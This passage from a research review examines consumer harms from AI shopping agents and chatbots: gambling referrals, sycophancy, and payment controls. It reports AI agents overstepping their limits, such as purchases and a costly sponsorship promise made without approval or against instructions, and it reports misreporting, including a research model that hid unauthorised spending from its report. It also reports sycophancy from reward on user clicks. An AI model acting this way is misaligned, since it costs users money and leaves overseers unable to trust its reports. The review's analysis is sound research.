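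Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked where people draw this line when shopping. Fifteen people, including two of the paper's authors, imagined themselves as particular shoppers and decided whether an agent should buy, ask first or not buy. The 270 cases differed in details such as the returns policy and how well the product information answered the shopper's concern. "Ask first" was the most common answer. Sixteen models given similar cases were too ready to buy, even when they had noted that important information was missing. The models had been told that the user didn't want interruptions and that a recommendation alone would leave the job unfinished, which encouraged them to buy.

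People set different limits, but each person was fairly consistent. From 30 to 40 of a person's decisions, a simple program could predict the rest correctly about 79% of the time. An agent could learn its user's limits this way, although what the program learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

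None of these studies measured spending, debt or regret over time, and no trial appears to have done so for people who delegate their purchases. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study, cited by Alavi and Nozari, in which sellers' shopping assistants increased sales and reduced returns. The drop in returns suggests that buyers got products that suited them better. But people also keep things they regret buying, and a seller's records don't show what customers spent elsewhere or whether they could afford it.

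### How far the results apply to personal agents

The book experiments show what a chatbot can do when a company tells it to persuade people, but not how often companies do this. A personal agent may not need to persuade anyone. Salvi and colleagues' participants saw several books and could resist the pitch, whereas an agent that returns a single basket of products can leave out the alternatives. Steering could therefore be easier than one would expect from the 61.2% figure. But an agent has less room to argue for a particular product when someone wants the cheapest printer ink than when they want a good novel.

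Companion apps sell time in conversation, while personal agents are supposed to save their users time. For an agent, the equivalent of a goodbye would be a user rejecting a shopping basket, withdrawing a standing instruction or cancelling a subscription. A reply such as "Before you cancel, I've found you something" would appeal to curiosity, as the most effective line in the companion experiments did. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a reply would work, but an unwanted purchase is a much larger loss than an extra minute of chat.

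Companions and assistants are also less distinct than they seem. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who relied on chatbots for emotional support, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks. All used general-purpose products. Most started with practical tasks such as drafting emails and drifted into personal conversations, often without noticing. Many carried on despite worrying about dependence, because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden their friends.

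The researchers recruited people who already used chatbots this way, so the study can't show how common the drift is. But a personal agent starts with the same practical tasks. If some users come to treat it as a confidant, the findings about attachment will apply to a product that can also spend their money.

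## Tests of products on the market and reported cases of harm

Tests of products on the market show how they behave under the training and instructions their makers use, although outside testers can't inspect either. In laboratory experiments, researchers write the chatbot's instructions or choose its reward themselves. Reports of individual cases can show what happened to real customers. Most of the evidence from these tests and reports still concerns chatbots, because few consumer agents could pay for anything before late 2026.

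Such reports often fail to distinguish between answering a request, encouraging use and completing a transaction. Suppose someone asks an AI product where to bet £20 on a football match. If it names a bookmaker, it has answered the request. If it adds that the bookmaker is ideal for beginners, or suggests betting £50, it has encouraged the bet. If it opens an account and places the bet, it has completed the transaction. An answer leaves the user's decision roughly unchanged, encouragement may change it, and completing the transaction removes the last chance to reconsider.

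### Unlicensed casinos in ten countries

Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists, tested seven chatbots in ten European countries over two weeks and published the results in March in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026). The chatbots were ChatGPT, Meta AI, Google's Gemini, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Mistral's Le Chat. Writing in each country's language, reporters asked in some prompts for online casinos with the best bonuses, and in others for casinos that don't check a player's age or that fall outside self-exclusion schemes, which let people block themselves from all legal online gambling in their country.

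The chatbots recommended gambling sites with no European licence in three-quarters of their replies. Regulators had already blacklisted or fined dozens of these sites. When reporters in the UK asked for casinos outside the national self-exclusion scheme, all seven chatbots recommended websites that the scheme might not cover.

All seven chatbots answered at least some of these requests, and some encouraged gambling, but none placed a bet. Meta AI described casinos without identity checks as the "Holy Grail!", and other replies called a site "great for novice gamblers". ChatGPT listed casinos outside the UK scheme but told players to do their own safety checks. In France, Copilot named ten casinos but warned about fraud and said it didn't encourage their use. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos.

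A chatbot can still do harm by answering when someone asks for a casino outside a gambling self-exclusion scheme. A person who has excluded themselves and asks this wants help breaking their own earlier commitment, like the user who set a deposit limit in January and wanted to exceed it in March. The chatbot can't tell whether the person asking has self-excluded, is a journalist or is just curious, but few people would ask if the scheme didn't apply to them.

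The replies to ordinary requests are harder to excuse. When reporters in Greece asked for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT promoted ten with "remarkable features", all of which were on the Greek regulator's blacklist. A user asking the same question would not have known they were leaving the legal market, where operators must offer certain protections.

The overall figure of three-quarters combines both kinds of request, so it doesn't show how often a customer who didn't ask for an unlicensed casino would be shown one. Peigné and Portocarrero don't give the number of replies or a separate result for each prompt. If half the prompts asked for casinos outside the rules and every reply to them named one, half the replies to ordinary requests would also have named an unlicensed site. If 70% of the prompts were of that kind, the figure for ordinary requests would be only about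 17%.

The test also can't show why the chatbots behaved this way. Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the training data. He says illegal operators fill the internet with promotional pages to capture search results, and models trained on those pages pick up their sales language. If he is right, the operators can steer users through a chatbot whose maker doesn't intend to promote gambling and earns nothing from it.

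OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and given factual information and lawful alternatives, but the Greek list appears to contradict this. Microsoft pointed to Copilot's safety systems and said it encourages users to check sources. The other five companies didn't reply.

### Election betting in Texas

A later test at Princeton University used far fewer prompts but repeated them, which makes its figures easier to interpret. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested the free versions of five chatbots: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Perplexity's free model. Betting on elections is a misdemeanour in Texas. Operators of prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, argue that federal law covers them instead of state law. Courts have not settled the question.

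In each run, the researchers first asked the chatbot whether election betting is legal in Texas. Then, in a fresh conversation, they posed as an Austin resident who wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race, asked for the odds and a place to bet, and followed up with a question about restrictions. They did this ten times on each chatbot, with memory switched off, and classified every reply by hand.

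| What the chatbot did | Runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Mentioned the Texas ban when asked about the law | 50 |
| Directed the user to a place to bet | 48 |
| Presented that place as a lawful way to bet | 37 |
| Mentioned the ban in the reply to the betting request | Fewer than 25 |

All the chatbots could describe the ban, but most did not mention it when the user needed to know about it. The user had to ask about restrictions in a separate message, and even then the chatbots generally continued to endorse the markets they had already linked to.

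The chatbots usually named Kalshi or Polymarket, though the user had mentioned no betting platform. Both companies have announced partnerships that put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. These commercial ties don't seem to fully explain the referrals, because chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't among those partners, made them too. Only two of the 50 runs failed to direct the user to a market, so the OpenAI and Anthropic chatbots must have done so in at least 18 of their 20 runs.

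This user had already decided to bet and had chosen the amount, so the replies mainly answered a request, although presenting a disputed practice as lawful also removes a reason to hesitate. A $100 bet is not necessarily harmful use, and the test measured only whether the replies took account of the law, not whether the user could afford the bet.

### Advice to people who drink or gamble too much

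Experienced clinicians can judge better than reporters whether an answer would help someone with an addiction. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* tested GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1, through Meta AI, with nine prompts based on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire about gambling behaviour. Twenty-three treatment professionals wrote their own answers to the prompts, then chose between the two models' answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

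More of the professionals preferred Llama's answer on seven of the nine prompts, though only by a slight margin overall. Their comments are more useful than that ranking, which doesn't establish that either model's answers were good enough. They found strengths in the answers, but also weaknesses, including encouragement to continue gambling, long-windedness and wording that a reader could easily misunderstand. Both models are now old, but the criticism shows that a chatbot can encourage gambling even when the prompt signals a gambling problem and the chatbot earns nothing from the bet.

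*Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026), published in the medical journal *NEJM AI*, tested seven publicly available chatbots, some general-purpose and others built for behavioural health. The study simulated a person who sent 25 messages over seven days, based on real Reddit posts. Four clinicians independently rated each transcript.

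The chatbots scored highest on empathy, averaging 4.6 out of 5, and lowest on the quality of their information, averaging 2.7. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of guidance that the clinicians considered inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate. Average scores varied widely between chatbots, from 2.1 to 4.5, but the specialised health products were not significantly better than the general ones.

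Training chatbots on users' approval might produce this gap between warmth and accuracy, because someone in distress can tell at once whether a reply is kind but may never find out that it was wrong. The study can't establish that cause. Kind wording may be easier to produce than sound medical information, and clinicians as well as users want the nonjudgmental language that all seven chatbots used. The study also used only one fictional drinker, so it couldn't measure whether the advice would have led anyone to drink more or less.

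### How often assistants use sales language

These tests probed for harmful replies by asking about gambling and drinking. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) studied ordinary shopping questions and found little language that pushes people to buy. A filter selected 279 conversations in which the user seemed to want help with a purchase, from 12,178 English-language conversations with a commercial purpose held between 2023 and 2025. Tannenbaum then searched the first reply in each for set phrases. Recommendations such as "best option" appeared in 22.6% of replies, and qualifications such as "it depends" in 39.1%. No reply contained phrases that push toward a transaction, such as "add to cart" or "start a trial".

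The filter also caught people who wanted a film recommendation, so Tannenbaum narrowed the sample to 56 conversations in which the user clearly meant to buy something. These still contained no transaction phrases. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 6.4%.

A newer set of 383 purchase questions, which Tannenbaum's company uses to track how AI products describe brands, gave similar results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

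| Wording of the question | Number of questions | GPT-5.4 replies with a transaction phrase | Gemini replies with a transaction phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a recommendation | 221 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Asks about prices or compares products | 120 | 0.21% | 1.04% |
| Mentions buying, booking or ordering | 42 | 9.52% | 14.29% |

When these assistants used transactional language, the user had usually used it first. This is evidence that general-purpose chatbots do not yet pressure users to buy things.

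This is much weaker evidence that chatbots don't steer users. Tannenbaum counted phrases rather than purchases, and a chatbot can sell a product without using any phrase on the list. For example, the persuasive chatbots in the book experiments by Salvi and colleagues disparaged the alternatives, which a count of transaction phrases would miss. The 2023 to 2025 analysis also covers only first replies, so it would miss pressure later in a conversation.

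Tannenbaum has a commercial interest in the subject. His company, AISO Boost, is associated with Javo, the sales agent described earlier, and benefits if retailers believe that ordinary assistants can't sell. The finding is reassuring for shoppers, but it also helps the company. The paper discloses the connection and plainly states the limits of phrase counting.

It also summarises results from a randomised trial of Javo covering 14.8 million visits to 100 retail websites. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo turned 21.6% more into buyers than a leading general-purpose model with the same interface and tools. Compared with having no agent, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

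This is stronger evidence than the phrase counts because it comes from real purchases and random assignment. A seller that trains an agent on sales conversations can get people to spend more in its shop. But the same people might otherwise have spent the extra money elsewhere, and some may have found something they needed and would have missed. Tannenbaum lists returns, complaints and cancellations among the trial's checks but does not give the results. Javo also works for the shop, not the shopper, so the trial shows what a personal agent may face when it buys from a shop, or what the maker of a personal agent could build if it chose to be paid by sellers.

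### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too agreeable. This is the closest known case of a widely used product failing in the way one would expect from the experiments on user approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, as well as flattering them.

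OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresh information, and it had seen memory make sycophancy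 worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks failed for reasons that would apply equally to a shopping agent. The update did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a product that harms sincere users by agreeing with them. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which had also been used in training, so it was bound to favour a model trained to get them.

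Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg example in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. The user had asked for encouragement, but a responsible adviser would have recognised a reason to refuse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the ChatGPT update as endorsing harmful statements.

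OpenAI's account is credible partly because it embarrasses the company and because OpenAI had data that outsiders lack, but it is an early assessment by the company itself. Several changes took effect at once, so unlike the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many received a harmful reply or acted on one.

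### Purchases and promises that nobody approved

*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes the best-documented case of an agent buying something without its user's consent. In February 2025, Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found eggs for $5.99, but the shop had a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 plus $18.24 in fees and tip, for a total of $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

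He had never told Operator to buy anything or given it a payment card. But he had logged it in to Instacart so that it could search, and his card was saved there. An agent that is logged in to a user's account may be able to spend the user's money, even when the user thinks of the task as research.

The rest of Fowler's account suggests that this purchase was a mistake rather than an attempt to increase sales. Operator turned down an Instacart membership that the site offered, which an agent trying to increase sales would probably have accepted. It also reported the total as $19.68, apparently because it had misread the checkout page. In another of his tests, it first misread the price of an internet plan, then worked out from the small print that the offer was a bad deal. The user still paid for the purchasing error, and the shop made money from it.

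OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and it admitted that this safeguard had failed. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that the fault had occurred more than once. Yet *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by AI systems, is based only on Fowler's column.

A more expensive case followed in January 2026. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company, asked an agent built on a service called Tasklet to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. It got the slot by agreeing, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss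 francs (about $31,000).

Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly €4,000 just to attend. The agent had only promised payment, so a rule that covered only card transactions wouldn't have stopped it. The agent was also pursuing Heyneman's own goal, and nothing in the account suggests that it favoured the organisers. The case looks more like excess than steering, because the agent treated a speaking slot as worth far more than its user could afford.

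Retailers have also complained that agents sell their products without their consent. Amazon's "Buy for Me" button sends an agent to buy a product from another company's website, using the payment and delivery details that the customer has already given Amazon. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) reports that dozens of retailers objected in January 2026 because Amazon had listed their products without asking. The Decoder describes how one of them received many orders for products that she had sold out of or no longer stocked. The agent was making purchases that customers had asked for, although some of the products were unavailable.

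These cases provide little evidence about agents that can pay, partly because such agents are so new. Speakers on a June 2026 panel agreed that a customer still couldn't easily get an agent to complete a purchase (Fortune, 2026). Dots have been able to pay only since 13 November. There appears to be no public record of Muse or a dot spending money without approval, but few such cases would be likely after three weeks of purchases by a small group of ChatGPT subscribers.

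### The lawsuits against Character.AI

The most serious allegations concern a companion app rather than a shopping agent. In October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son killed himself, Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI in a federal court in Florida, along with Google, which had business ties with the company. She alleged that the company had designed the app to keep children hooked, that its characters had drawn her son into a sexualised relationship, and that it had failed to protect him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar cases. In a Texas case, parents alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents.

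Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025, the Florida judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge did not decide whether the app had caused the death, because a judge ruling on whether a case may proceed assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and leaves the evidence for later.

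That evidence never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. The settlements don't establish whether the allegations were true. They also meant that no trial would examine how Character.AI had trained its models or which measures of engagement it had used, the information that would help most in deciding whether a wish for longer sessions caused the harm.

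The allegations are consistent with some experimental evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found that Character.AI's characters put emotional pressure on about a quarter of users who said goodbye. But prolonging a chat by a minute is very different from causing a death, and many things can contribute to a suicide. The cases concern encouragement and emotional dependence, and none involves an agent completing a purchase.

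### Why the evidence doesn't give a rate of harm

A headline such as "three-quarters of replies" is easily mistaken for the risk that users face. A rate of harm depends on several quantities, and a test with chosen prompts measures only one of them. For a particular kind of request, the number of harmful outcomes in a million conversations is

1,000,000 × r × b × a × h

where r is the share of conversations that contain such a request, b is the chance of a bad reply, a is the chance that the user acts on it, and h is the chance that acting on it leaves them worse off than they would have been without the reply.

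The Texas test estimates b at 0.96 for that wording on those five chatbots, if directing the user to a betting market counts as a bad reply. At that rate, there would be 960 bad replies per million conversations if one conversation in 1,000 contained such a request, but only about ten if one in 100,000 did. The test doesn't show which frequency is closer to the truth, and it doesn't measure a or h. Someone who has already decided to bet $100 could find a market through a search engine, so h may be small even if the user loses the bet.

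Testers choose prompts that seem likely to reveal a fault, which is sensible but tends to make b higher than it would be for an average question on the same subject. Other features of the tests could make b too low. Prem and Kshirsagar switched off memory and started each conversation afresh, which makes runs comparable but hides any behaviour that depends on knowing the user, such as the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

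An individual case shows that something has happened at least once, but not how often it happens. For example, Operator bought a carton of eggs without approval, which would be far more alarming if it had made 50 purchases by then than if it had made 50 million.

The number of known cases is also a poor guide to the number of actual ones. Fowler had an alert on his card and a newspaper column where he could report what happened. Most people have no such outlet, and Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that many wouldn't notice a smaller loss. An agent may also leave unauthorized spending out of its own report. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that spent nearly worthless test tokens without permission and didn't mention it in its final report. OpenAI found out three months later.

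Companies' records may hide such purchases too. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that the American retailer Target now treats any order by its shopping assistant as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant made a mistake. Under that rule, a count of unauthorised orders would be zero by definition. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that a shop may know which company an agent comes from but not which agent it is. The shop's record of a purchase may then not match the payment company's, and an investigator couldn't easily trace the order back to the user's request.

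To estimate how often agents buy things that people didn't approve or later regret, an investigator would have to ask buyers about a random sample of agents' purchases. If one purchase in 10,000 went through without consent, the investigator would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Only the makers of agents, large shops and payment companies handle enough purchases to do this. Regret would take longer to measure than consent, because buyers may not realize for weeks that they didn't need what the agent bought.

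## Company rules and product controls

Companies that make agents limit them through rules for how the model should behave and controls in the product, such as a security check before payment. A model learns the rules in training but may still break them. A control usually runs in separate software, so it works even when the model's decision is bad, but only in situations its designers foresaw.

### Rules for the model

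OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, describe how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A shopping agent that hid a cheaper pair of shoes would not support its user's ability to choose.

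In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But OpenAI itself decides which time is beneficial, so it could count an hour of chat about sofas as either careful research or wasted time.

The Spec also sets which instructions the model should follow when they conflict. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) ranked OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its other instructions, then those of the developer who builds an app on the model, and then the user's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new versions and found this order essentially unchanged. In a retailer's shopping app, the retailer is the developer, so its instructions outrank the customer's.

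OpenAI forbids using its models for manipulation in any product, but a retailer could presumably still tell the model to show the retailer's own brand first. The Spec's overview relies on competition to discourage developers from restricting users too much. But competition works badly when customers can't see what they have missed, as the example of the two pairs of shoes showed.

Text on a web page has no authority under the Spec, so a shop can't legitimately give the agent orders by hiding them in a product description. This rule does little to limit the influence of ranking, because a shop that lists its most profitable laptop first isn't giving the agent an instruction. Agents in the CAVEAT marketplaces were easily swayed by such placement.

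The October update is more directly relevant to excess. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to check with users, without deciding for them, when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection or when there is a new opportunity they might want. An agent could apply the first instruction by asking whether someone needs a fifth pair of running shoes, and the second by telling them about a shoe sale. These instructions can have opposite effects on spending, and a maker that wanted more sales could emphasize the second.

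OpenAI also now allows an explicit instruction to override its rule about controlling side effects, which users and developers previously couldn't override. Mowshowitz cites an AI model's view that this changes little in practice. For a shopper, a side effect might be a trial membership that the agent accepts to get free delivery. A new rule bars the model from getting round restrictions by delegating the forbidden action, so an agent that has reached its spending limit shouldn't ask another agent to pay.

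Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, is more explicit about engagement. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude not to optimise for engagement or reliance, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about the user would be. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users. A shop could still limit Claude to the shop's own stock, in which case customers would get honest advice that might leave out products that suit them better.

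Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Promises about advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for American adults on the Free and Go plans. It promises that ads don't influence answers and that conversations stay private. eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* reports that ads are labeled "sponsored" and appear separately from the answer. Only Pro subscribers can use ChatGPT Wallet, and they see no ads under these terms.

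A promise about ads doesn't cover every way to earn money from a recommendation. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, shops paid it a fee on purchases. OpenAI said that it ranked products purely on relevance and that the fee didn't affect results (Fortune, 2025). But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. The fee itself may have had no weight, but a shop that joined the paid service gained an advantage over one that didn't. The reason could be convenience for users or income for OpenAI, and the ranking would look the same either way.

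OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet for now, according to Constantin, so it has no direct reason to prefer one seller over another. It still has some reason to prefer a sale to no sale. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payment products, told CNBC that when people find something they are excited to buy, the company wants "to get them through to that endpoint", Inquisitr reports.

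In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic ruled out advertising in Claude, including sponsored links, advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and product placements that users hadn't asked for. It also expressed interest in agents that handle whole purchases, provided that the user starts the process. These rules would exclude a paid suggestion to buy Halloween costumes, but they don't settle whether Anthropic could take commission on a purchase that the user started. Anthropic also left itself room to revisit the policy if it explained why.

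Meta says that Muse contains no ads and that it keeps users' conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this separation is currently "a policy rather than a property of the system", because Meta could still see the conversations. Meta plans a confidential version in which it can't observe what happens in the user's workspace.

Even that version would leave two gaps. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure the effect of their ads, so Meta might learn about a purchase without reading the conversation. The advertising business could also still influence Muse, so Meta would need a separate rule to ensure that its relationships with advertisers didn't affect which costumes Muse suggested, or whether it suggested costumes at all.

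### A purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose a dot has found a pair of running shoes for $75. The user has already added a card to ChatGPT Wallet. The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The dot prepares the order on the shop's website.
2. The user sees the seller, the items, the total and the chosen card.
3. The user approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check, and OpenAI keeps a record of what the user allowed.
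4. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The dot pays with the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

The seller's name comes from InternetUA's description of the approval screen, and the last two steps come from *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). The token doesn't exist until the user approves, so an agent that skipped the approval would have no token to pay with. ChatGPT Wallet can't protect a card that a user has saved with a shopping service, such as the Instacart card that Operator used when it bought eggs without permission.

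The record of approval can help either side in a dispute. It would support a user whose agent bought different shoes from the ones they approved, but it would count against a user who regretted buying the pair they had approved. Users keep their card's usual protection for problems such as defective goods, but it doesn't cover regret. The approval screen also doesn't show any cheaper option that the agent passed over.

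Muse puts a separate system called Sentinel between the agent and the internet. Constantin describes how Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to change something, gives each permission a time limit, and asks the user before consequential actions. It lets low-risk tasks proceed without asking. Meta's definition of low risk matters a lot, because software that assesses each order separately may classify a £3 order as harmless.

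### Ten approved orders

Suppose someone wants to spend no more than £150 a month on clothes. Their agent suggests ten items at £30 each that month, and they approve every one. Each item is cheap, fits well and does what the seller promised.

| Order | Amount on the approval screen | Total for the month | Result under a £150 monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £30 | £30 | Goes through |
| Fifth | £30 | £150 | Goes through |
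| Sixth | £30 | £180 | Blocked |
| Tenth | £30 | £300 | Blocked |

If approval is the only control, the person spends £300, twice their limit, without making a mistake on any screen. On each screen they approve £30 for one item, but their limit applies to the total. A maximum price per order wouldn't help either, because it doesn't limit the number of orders.

A spending cap should count orders that the shop has accepted but not yet charged, later subscription payments, and promises to pay, such as the Davos sponsorship. If someone gives Muse and a dot a £150 cap each, the two agents can spend £300 between them. The bank could add up the charges on a shared card, but it often can't see what the person bought. The agent's maker sees the items but not the spending elsewhere.

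Changing the cap also needs to be harder than approving an order. If a button beside the sixth order raises the limit to £200, the cap becomes one more approval screen. A simpler improvement, which would leave the choice with the user, would be to show the running total on every screen. The sixth request would then read "£30, which takes you to £180 of your £150 limit".

### Limits that users could set in advance

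Apart from approval and age checks, most of the controls that would help with excess are still plans or proposals. OpenAI hasn't yet added the limits it expects users to set in ChatGPT Wallet. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (June 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Visa yet knew exactly what agent payments would look like for users. Google's AP2 protocol can already express such user-set limits, but shoppers benefit only if their agent's maker offers those settings.

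| Control | Status | Harmful use it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | In ChatGPT Wallet and Muse | Unwanted or dangerous purchases, one at a time | Ignores the total and relies on attention |
| Spending cap | Planned for ChatGPT Wallet; possible under AP2 | Excess | Misses spending through other agents or cards |
| Category or brand limits | Categories planned for ChatGPT Wallet; brands possible under AP2 | Dangerous products, excess in one category | A safe category can contain an unsafe product |
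| List of approved sellers | Proposal | Dangerous products | A large marketplace hosts many unknown sellers |
| Expiry of standing instructions | Time limits planned for ChatGPT Wallet; possible under AP2 | Excess | The agent can still buy too much before the date |
| Waiting period | Proposal for agents | Excess | Doesn't stop a lasting compulsion |
| Age check | In ChatGPT and ChatGPT Wallet | Dangerous products and excess among children | Doesn't protect adults |
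| Self-exclusion | In licensed gambling; a proposal for agents | Excess | Unlicensed sites ignore it |
| Limits on hours of use | In ChatGPT's parental controls | Excess screen time, dependence | A parent has to set them |

Standing instructions should expire. An instruction to buy running shoes under £80, for example, should end once the agent has bought a pair, or after a set time if it hasn't. Thirty days might suit shoes, while an instruction to reorder cat food could run longer. The renewal request could also show the user what the agent has spent so far.

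A list of approved sellers could keep an agent away from an unlicensed pharmacy, but it would help less on a marketplace where thousands of businesses sell under one name. Category limits have a similar weakness, because an unsafe slimming pill may be listed in the same category as ordinary vitamins. Spending limits don't check products against safety warnings and recalls, so the agent would need to do this itself to catch the pill.

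**Age.** ChatGPT Wallet is open only to people aged 18 or over. ChatGPT also estimates users' ages. Adults it wrongly flags as under 18 can verify their age, according to SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026*. Mistaking a child for an adult is more dangerous and less likely to prompt a complaint. Parents can restrict the hours when a teenager uses ChatGPT and switch off its memory, according to MacRumors' *You Can Now Buy Stuff Directly in ChatGPT* (2025). Switching off memory might also make it harder for a chatbot to single out a vulnerable user, although a model in the training experiments could do this from the conversation alone.

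**Self-exclusion and waiting.** Self-exclusion schemes bind licensed gambling companies but not a person's AI agent. An agent could let users exclude themselves from gambling directly, but they would have to tell an AI company about their gambling problem. Some British banks already let customers block gambling payments and make them wait two or three days to remove the block. Unless the casino disguises what kind of business it is, such a block should also stop purchases made with a payment token, because the charge still reaches the real card.

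Very few of these controls address dependence on the agent. Spending limits may even make it easier for users to stop paying attention, because they make delegation safer. An agent could sometimes ask the user to choose among three suitable products, which would keep the user in practice but save less time.

### Do people read what they approve?

A face scan confirms who approved a purchase, but not whether they read the screen. In a laboratory study of an older kind of approval screen, *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. People probably read a payment screen more carefully, at least the first few times, because it is shorter and involves money.

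The best evidence on how users' supervision of agents changes with experience comes from programming. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or switch on automatic approval for a whole session. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent for around 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%.

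However, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This can be a sensible response to an agent that has proved reliable.

The same change would be riskier for a shopper. A programmer can often see an error as it appears and restore the earlier version of the code. Someone who steps in after a purchase has to return the item, and a lost bet can't be undone. Programmers also supervise the agent for hours as part of their job, while a shopper may see an approval request on a phone during dinner.

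The study also doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. Users deliberately switch on automatic approval, which ChatGPT Wallet doesn't yet offer. People who reached 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, with cautious users giving up earlier. A consumer study would need to follow the same people over months and occasionally insert a wrong item or an inflated total into a harmless test order. If participants caught nine out of ten errors in the first week but only five out of ten by the third month, that would be direct evidence that approving without checking had become a habit.

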